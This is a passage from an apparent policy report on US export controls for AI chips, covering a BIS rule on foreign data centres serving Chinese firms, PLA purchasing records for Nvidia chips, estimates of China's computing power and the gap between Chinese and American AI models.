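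The rule regulates the chip and still does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who exports a controlled chip, or moves it between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre serving certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies when the data centre gives them access to chips with a combined TPP, the legal measure of speed, of more than 12,000,000. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will decide applications case by case.

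Several provisions are meant to prevent easy ways around this:

- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites that share work and data over a network as a single system.
- A later change of use also needs a licence. If a data centre receives its chips lawfully and then takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must apply.
- Putting American chips into a foreign-made machine does not remove them from the rule, however small their share of its value.
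- Data centres, foundries and exporters must look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off chips that have been running in Malaysia for two years, but it can stop the operator from buying the next generation.

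The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the posts, videos or products that a website shows each user. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI. The exemption could matter a good deal to Chinese social media and shopping companies, some of which also develop language models. The same chips can run both kinds of system, and an outsider cannot easily tell which one a customer is running.

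The new requirement may also leave a gap inside the United States. In export law, a "transfer (in-country)" takes place within a foreign country, so the requirement appears not to cover a data centre in the United States that never exports its chips, even if it has Chinese customers. American courts and investigators could at least reach those customers.

### What the threshold allows

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s or roughly 330 of the newer B200s.

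At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier on 15 trillion tokens, or 23 days on 1.4 trillion. A model ten times as large, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take more than six years. The threshold therefore allows companies to train a capable small model but not a leading one, which fits the stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced AI.

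The limit leaves far more room for running a finished model. At 30% utilisation, 758 H100s could process about 5.8 billion input tokens an hour, more than the imaginary force of three million staff would need if each used 10,000 tokens a day. A company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because joining the sites would probably make them "linked", but separate sites can answer separate questions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) lists the threshold and how linked sites are added up as key matters for companies to raise with BIS. It suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

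### Five more countries, foundries and the Diffusion Rule

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both companies still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

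The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip rules against governments that tolerate evasion. This is a heavy burden for a country like Singapore, because much legitimate trade passes through it.

The rule removes some of the ways a foundry can show that an advanced processor is not a controlled AI chip, if the designer or its parent company is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have accelerators made abroad under another description, which is how TSMC dies reached Huawei.

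The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, but keeps the global reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### Reasons, objections and reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule on the grounds that rented computing power could train and run models used to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and sabotage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It gives no example of an armed force that has rented chips for these purposes. The PLA would take a risk by processing secret data in a foreign building that American inspectors might visit, so it is more likely to benefit indirectly, from Chinese companies that train models abroad and supply them to the PLA at home.

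Lawyers at Morrison Foerster have questioned what the rule implies about earlier remote access, calling some of BIS's statements on its legality "contestable". A data centre that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could be accused of having broken the law all along. Operators also have to establish who ultimately owns a customer. Megaspeed's changes of ownership suggest this can be difficult even for governments.

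Huang's economic argument for selling chips to China also applies to renting them, and foreign data centres could lose customers if rentals were restricted. But as long as Huawei is short of chips, Chinese developers who lose their rented computing power will find it hard to replace.

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the same disagreement could return with each one. In early December, the first deadline for data centres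 was still more than two months away, and it was not yet known how many would apply or what BIS would approve.

### Chips already in China

The November rule cannot restrict chips that are already in China, whether they were smuggled in, sold lawfully by Nvidia (the H20s and H200s) or made by Huawei. A Chinese cloud company can rent them to any customer that Beijing permits, without involving a foreign data centre or American exporter that BIS could threaten. BIS can try to withhold replacements and spare parts, but accelerators wear out slowly. A PLA unit that needs a few servers was always safer renting them from a data centre in China.

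## What Chinese military purchasing records show

China does not publish how many AI chips its armed forces have or how it uses them. The best public evidence comes from notices that PLA units post online to attract bids, often from companies that have never worked for them. Researchers have collected thousands of these notices, and members of Congress cite them when arguing for tighter export controls.

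A unit publishes a request, chooses a supplier and announces the award, but the later delivery and use usually leave no public trace. A request is evidence only that someone wants a chip. An award is better evidence that the chip will arrive, because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before naming it the winner, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026).

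### Three collections of records

CSET's *Silicon Twist* was published in June 2022, four months before Washington's general restrictions on AI chips. It examined 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi and Xilinx (now part of AMD), had designed nearly all of them. It also searched for orders of high-end Chinese AI chips and found none.

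Every contract went to a Chinese intermediary, and none of the seven suppliers was on an American blacklist. CSET found that probably none of the chips needed an export licence. Most were GPUs, which the United States did not control at the time, and the US rule on military users did not cover chips made and shipped abroad. CSET recommended controls based on a chip's technical characteristics, and BIS took that approach in October 2022.

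Ninety-seven chips would fill about twelve servers. The PLA may well have ordered more, since it awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts over roughly the same months, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. CSET could not confirm that the suppliers delivered the 97 chips, but it judged them capable of doing so.

*China's Military AI Wish List* draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset. PLA units wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar data, control more than 80 aircraft at once and generate fake videos. None of the projects was for a major weapon system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Some requests named Nvidia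 or AMD chips. But Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type and left most chip purchases for a later study, so the total measures the PLA's interest in AI but not its demand for American hardware.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. Because units may not announce every award and one request can lead to several contracts, the ratio of awards to requests, about one third, doesn't show what share of requests succeeded.

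WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese firms, has published the most detailed figures on chips. Its report, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of these records specify an accelerator model.

| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | American rule on sales to ordinary Chinese buyers |
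|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Allowed until October 2023 |

These counts include records from before and after the restrictions. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so Chinese companies could lawfully stock it for about two years, though some PLA buyers were already on the Entity List by then.

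The largest contract that WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 machines. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it to the Chinese distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan (about $55 million), or 835,000 yuan per machine. A server with eight H200s cost around 2 million yuan in late 2025, so these machines probably held fewer or weaker accelerators. If they averaged two accelerators each, the cluster would still contain almost ten times as many as CSET found in all the 2020 records.

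WireScreen traced 374 firms behind the purchases, from large listed companies to one-person businesses that existed only to bid for contracts from a single blacklisted buyer. Some had switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day. Military buyers also often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from the Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur, which made the purchases look domestic.

### Requests for American chips

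McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA gets American computing power both by acquiring American chips and by adopting Chinese AI models that civilian companies trained on such chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. It wanted to use a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba to model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects, which affect how they appear to radar and heat sensors. Sixteen H100s are enough to adapt a model of this size to new data, but far too few to train one from scratch. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with H20s to run simulations.

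Operational units have also sought small numbers of chips. In January 2024 a unit of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's branch for cyberwarfare, asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Password cracking doesn't need a large cluster because each processor can test different guesses independently. In 2023 another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other American companies. WireScreen thinks it was building a range for practising attacks on networks that use such equipment.

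The clearest recent award comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista found that it bought two H200s through a Chinese dealer in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The buyer was the university's management school, so the purchase is better evidence that a blacklisted institution can obtain the chips than that it used them for weapons research. Beihang University, which also has close ties to the arms industry, bought four A800s in April.

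### Chinese models trained on American chips

The PLA can also benefit from American chips that it never buys. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese developers. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, learned on American-designed hardware. The PLA wanted DeepSeek's models for several kinds of work:

- A system to command a group of unmanned vehicles
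- A cyber range, or practice network, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration"
- Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparison of images
- Propaganda and "psychological attack"

Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of such tenders over six months. The PLA's purchasing platform carries about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny part of Chinese military purchasing. But many of them led to contracts to build the tools, and private companies won most of those contracts.

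One of the biggest contract winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. Such a system can run a DeepSeek model on Chinese chips, even though American chips may have helped to train it. Better policing of PLA chip purchases would not stop this, but restricting DeepSeek's access to chips could at least hold back its later models. DeepSeek also reportedly trained its models partly on the output of American models, a technique called distillation that chip controls do not prevent.

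Some Chinese military researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small vehicles and warn that a lighter model reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others worry about data leaks and about tests too small to support firm conclusions. These objections suggest that some of the systems may never get past trials.

### Renting computing time inside China

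A PLA unit can also rent American chips from a Chinese company. In July 2024 one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core is one of a processor's calculating units) and required a supplier that could provide A100s or Nvidia's older V100s. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force later awarded a contract for GPU time worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) to Paratera, a listed company that resells capacity in commercial data centres.

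A chip rented by the PLA may have entered China years earlier for a civilian customer, so customs officers have no shipment to stop and BIS has no new sale to license. The same chip can serve a civilian company one day and a PLA unit the next. The licences for H200 exports require Chinese buyers to keep military users out, but that requirement does not cover smuggled chips or those that arrived before the rule.

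Rental prices are low. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan a contract. If each contract covered one server running around the clock, the price was about 10.8 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour. This estimate is plausible, since a supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences listed H800s at 10 yuan an hour. On that estimate, renting eight H200s for seven months cost about as much as buying one of the two H200s that the management school bought in October, after prices had risen sharply.

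At 10 yuan an hour, the Joint Logistics Support Force's 20 million yuan would pay for 2 million chip-hours. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly 410,000 chip-hours. Even this modest contract could therefore pay for that training run more than four times, if Paratera could supply a thousand connected H800s at that price. The PLA may instead have rented weaker chips for smaller jobs.

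The PLA can rent only the computing capacity that Chinese data centres have. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026) identified projects worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that developers had designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never lead to a working data centre. One site in Gansu expected thousands of chips by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived. The projects are largely civilian, and Baptista does not link them as a group to the PLA, but any that succeed will add to the capacity that military customers could rent.

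### Gaps in the evidence

None of the studies can establish how many American chips the PLA has. They rely on unclassified notices, and it isn't clear whether these overstate or understate the PLA's use of American chips. Secret programmes might get the best smuggled chips, or they might face the strictest rules against foreign technology.

Individual notices can also be vague. In June 2026 the blacklisted supercomputing centre in Jinan bought "one batch" of Nvidia equipment for 148,500 yuan ($22,000). Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) could not establish how many units that meant, or whether the graphics cards were the restricted version or one Nvidia had designed for China. The batch also included a small desktop AI computer that ordinary Chinese customers can lawfully buy but the Jinan centre cannot. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement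 of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists Shanghai Maritime University's tender for two A800s among its examples of procurement, although the university had not yet chosen a supplier.

Counting records can even make successful controls look like failures, because a unit that fails twice to buy a set of chips and then succeeds may leave three requests for it. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that some tenders for American AI equipment from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force, fell through after the controls of 2022 and 2023, and that the institute had to advertise them again in another form.

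The New York Times noted that the records behind WireScreen's findings show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but do not document final delivery. WireScreen, which has a commercial reason to make its findings sound dramatic, goes further. It says in its announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and its analyst John Costello told the Times for the same article that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. WireScreen's and CSET's findings are also hard to check, because WireScreen releases its full report only on request and CSET leaves out references to individual documents, which are no longer online.

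### Nvidia's denial

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The company's spokesman, John Rizzo, later told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA has requested, and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Rizzo had told Reuters in 2025 that small quantities of old, second-hand products do not enable "anything new", and that using restricted products for military purposes would be impractical without Nvidia's support and maintenance.

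Some of the evidence supports him. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this independently, but it also found PLA-linked organisations seeking and using Huawei chips. CSET had found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records. But a requirement for domestic equipment is weaker evidence if a Sugon server containing Nvidia chips can satisfy it.

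Patents suggest that researchers with military ties still often use Nvidia's chips. Reuters found that the National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-focused universities mentioned the A100 in 35 patent applications over two years, and Huawei's Ascend in 15. In June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed another patent, for detecting targets in images from a distance, and said it had used A100s to train the model. Patents are better evidence of use than purchase requests, but the universities may have bought the chips before the export controls took effect.

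Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips fits the training of the largest models, but most PLA requests are for much smaller jobs. A small order can still be useful, because a few servers can run a finished model or crack passwords. Small orders also support Nvidia's case, because Huawei could easily supply the few dozen Ascends needed to replace the laboratory's sixteen H100s. The claim of "millions to spare" is less believable, given Huawei's shortages at home.

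The PLA could probably manage without Nvidia's chips for most small tasks, as Nvidia says, but Huang was wrong to suggest that the PLA does not want them. Units may ask for Nvidia chips because their programmers already use CUDA or because a particular program runs well on them. The New York Times also raises the possibility that some units want to take the chips apart to copy them or find their weaknesses.

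### Demand, access and military effect

The PLA's demand for American chips is well established. CSET and WireScreen both found requests for them from nearly every branch, and from before and after the controls. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that China was trying to evade the controls to get advanced chips for military AI, and that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed Nvidia's and AMD's (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026)). None of the purchasing studies measures the PLA's demand for American chips against its demand for Chinese ones.

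The Chinese military very likely has access to these chips, but the scale of that access is unknown. Besides the awards and patents, the evidence includes a July 2026 report in The Wire China, described in CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), that Nvidia's partners in China had supplied organisations linked to the military. Most purchases with known quantities involve a few chips or servers, and the 474-machine cluster is a rare exception. Costello believes that the controls slowed military buyers and raised their costs, and that the buyers needed about a year to adapt. The buyers lowered some of their technical requirements and bought through companies that hid the PLA's role.

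There is little evidence of military effect, and nobody has shown publicly that a PLA unit fights better because it has American chips. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the assessments may be poor even if they are fast.

If it lost those chips, the PLA would probably have to spend some money and do some reprogramming for its small systems. The loss could matter more in research, where a shortage limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

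## How far the controls have shifted the balance of computing power

Export controls affect the military balance only indirectly. They leave China with fewer chips, which may make its AI weaker or scarcer and its forces less effective as a result. Researchers can estimate China's computing power to within a factor of two or three, and roughly how many months Chinese models trail American ones, but not how much of that delay the controls caused. There is almost no direct evidence that the controls have affected China's fighting power.

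### Chinese and American totals

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published soon after the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, is the fullest public count of China's computing power. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and converts each type into H100-equivalents based on its speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
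|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Company accounts support the figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips. The rental figure comes from a simulation based on reports of particular projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Malaysia. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the chips needed to train and run China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

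The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Chinese companies could use roughly 14% of them, at home or abroad. Epoch AI, which traces chips through customs records, finds that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. If those shares apply to the 20 million, the United States has about 14 million, seven times as many as China has on its own soil and five times as many as Chinese companies can use in total.

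Other estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips. A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of large clusters includes only Chinese systems that researchers have verified, so it describes its result as a lower bound. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes China's own figure for June 2025, which was 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gave twice that figure for the end of 2025.

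A count of chips is also a poor measure of how well they work. ChinaTalk's method gives an H20 only 15% of the value of an H100, although an H20 can generate answers faster. It counts Huawei's chips at their full rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. And many chips may be idle. In 2025, AI Frontiers cited media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, partly because state-owned companies had bought them for political reasons and ran their data centres badly.

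The gap in new production is wider than the gap in existing chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. New capacity soon exceeds old capacity, because the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of nearly $1 trillion worldwide.

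Renting could have offset much of this. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported an October forecast that the computing power China rents abroad would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase would have added almost two-thirds to ChinaTalk's total. The rule of 19 November therefore threatens the fastest-growing part of China's supply, if BIS enforces it.

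### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

National totals don't show how much computing power one company can use for a single training run. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which limits how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of AI equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour suggested that three of the buildings were running.

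Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales that Horinger probably contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, may be larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2. It could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects slower growth at Horinger, to 141,000 in early 2028.

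### What 890,000 H200s would add

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates the effect of selling China as many H200s as the January 2026 rule allowed. American buyers had bought a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips the year before, and the rule allowed China half that number, about 890,000. IAPS concluded that this many H200s would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline.

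Each H200 counts as one H100, so the percentage increase is

increase = 890,000 ÷ baseline × 100

An increase of 250% implies a baseline of 356,000 H100-equivalents, and a larger increase implies a smaller baseline. That figure is less than half of ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips alone. It fits what China might have added from other sources in one year better than it fits China's total existing stock. The same shipment would be a very different percentage increase over other baselines.

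| Baseline | H100-equivalents | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by IAPS | 356,000 | 250% |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | About 860,000 | 103% |
| All chips inside China | 1.8 million | 49% |
| Chips inside China and rented abroad | 2.8 million | 32% |
| Top of ChinaTalk's range | 4.8 million | 19% |

The Huawei figure converts Epoch AI's production estimates into H100 equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76 H100s and each Ascend 950 as about 0.5. The baseline for chips inside China could be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The 1.1 million figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate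 of smuggling to the end of 2025, but within its range.

IAPS is right that the sales would have been large, but "over 250%" is a poor guide to their effect on the total computing power China could use. An increase of a third to a half is more realistic. The added computing power would have helped more with running models than with training them, because the H200 has fast memory. With 100,000 or fewer H200s in use on the mainland, the actual increase has been under 6%.

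The effect on a single company could have been much greater. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. By November, Colossus 2 had grown so much that the same purchase would have matched only a quarter of its computing power.

### How many months Chinese models trail

Researchers can measure the gap in time by how long a Chinese model takes to match a score that an American model has reached. In late November, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) put the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also expects the gap to reach up to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more".

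Some comparisons show a smaller gap. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, but well behind in chips and cloud infrastructure. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Brookings finds a clear American lead across many tests, including long tasks that a model carries out by itself. These comparisons cover only models available for testing, so they miss any that companies in either country keep for internal use.

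### Chips, money and distillation

The United States' lead of three to nine months over China is surprisingly small given that it has five times the computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes this to both countries dividing their chips among many companies, so the relevant ratio is between individual developers. The paper estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%.

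Those shares imply that OpenAI had five to ten times as much computing power as DeepSeek. DeepSeek should be 14 to 20 months behind if the computing power needed for a given capability halves every six months, or seven to ten months behind if it halves every three. The slower rate would suggest that Chinese developers make up for most of their shortage in other ways, whereas at the faster rate the shortage alone would explain most of the gap. Nobody knows the rate precisely enough to choose between these estimates, so there is no sound basis for attributing a percentage of the gap to chips.

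Chinese companies can compensate for having few chips by distilling American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. "Much" may be too strong, because the committee wants penalties for distillation and other developers can reach similar results through their own research. But distillation would help explain how Chinese companies stay close behind with few chips. It also makes them depend on American progress, and American companies have begun to restrict it. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the chip controls or the restrictions on distillation caused it.

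A lack of talent is unlikely to explain the gap, since Chinese developers do so well with so few chips. Besides the controls, a more plausible cause is that Chinese companies have less money. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. American companies would probably have more chips even without the controls.

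Yet companies applied to sell China 3.4 million H200s and similar chips in six months. At $25,000 each, these would have cost $85 billion. Even if many of the applications were inflated, they suggest Chinese buyers would spend much more if they could. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on advanced chips were. The controls are probably the main reason developers like DeepSeek are short of chips, but Beijing's own import limits contributed in 2026.

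### Shortages and Huawei chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect an entire AI industry more than any single training run. A company can gather its best chips for one important model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing R1 in early 2025, presumably because it could not meet demand, and a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that shortages could slow the adoption of AI (AI Frontiers). By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers had learned to manage scarce computing power, according to Alvin Wang Graylin in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

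Chinese companies use Huawei chips mostly to run models, which relieves this kind of shortage. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That would take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even if Huawei delivered all 160,000, they would equal only about 80,000 H100s, which is roughly the computing power of Horinger.

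Training on Chinese chips is becoming more plausible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If each chip had three-quarters of the computing power of an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about three months, or six at half that utilisation. The claim is therefore arithmetically possible, but the calculation does not show that the chips ran reliably for that long or that the model is any good.

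The controls have had a clearer effect on China's exports of AI hardware. In 2025, AI Frontiers found only one announced sale of Huawei's AI chips for a data centre abroad, of 3,000 chips to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later withdrew the announcement. But Chinese models can spread without Chinese chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that they also run on American chips and cloud services.

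### From computing power to military power

Nobody has published a convincing test of how computing power affects the Chinese military's performance, and the few American results do not separate the effect of computing power from that of other improvements. Such a test would give similar units different amounts of computing power and measure how quickly and accurately they found targets, or how often they won an exercise. A before-and-after study of a force that had lost access to chips or models would also help.

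Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that, with the Maven Smart System, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is evidence that software can save a great deal of staff time. But sensors and networks also improved over those two decades, and the comparison doesn't show that more chips would have saved more time. Ukraine's gains from autonomous drones came from cheap modules, which the controls on advanced chips don't cover.

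National totals of computing power matter little while armed forces use only a small part of them. The hypothetical force of three million staff using reasoning models needed about 5,000 H100s, less than 0.3% of the computing power inside China. Much heavier use of AI could change this. At the rate in the earlier example, a million AI agents would need 1.3 million H100s, almost three-quarters of the computing power inside China but only 9% of the American total. At that scale, American forces could run many more agents than Chinese forces, if commanders had useful work for them.

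Slow military adoption can also cancel a lead in AI models. Suppose American companies release a model six months before China has one of equal capability. If the US military takes 12 months to put its model into service and the PLA takes five, the PLA will have its version in use a month earlier. The two forces turn civilian AI into military tools in different ways.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
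| Models | Mostly closed models, under contracts with a few companies | Often open-weight models, which contractors adapt |
| Computing power | Large commercial clouds with secure regions | Own servers, small purchases and rented machines |
| Pace | Goal of 30 days for new models, but cloud orders alone average 45 working days | Many experimental projects with deadlines of three to six months |
| Main risk from suppliers | A company refuses a use, or the government bans the company | Later models arrive late because developers lack chips |
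| Recent use in a major war | Iran, 2026 | None since 1979 |

American forces have access to better models and far more computing hardware, but the quarrel with Anthropic showed that a dispute over terms can force them to change suppliers. Chinese units can download a model without negotiating with its developer, but they then have to connect it to sensors, weapons and secret networks, and many small experiments may never become a system the whole force can use. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, a sign that Washington regards links between companies and military units as a military concern, though such links do not measure combat performance.

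The United States probably has an advantage in data, because it has recorded real operations for decades, while the PLA relies more on exercises and simulations. Organisation is harder to compare. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany had grouped its tanks in divisions that had radios and were trained to act quickly. A force with fewer chips could likewise do better if its officers trusted the software when it was right, ignored it when it was wrong and could act on its advice in time. This may be difficult for the PLA because it insists on central control, and for American forces because their rules keep data in separate systems.

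### What the controls cost

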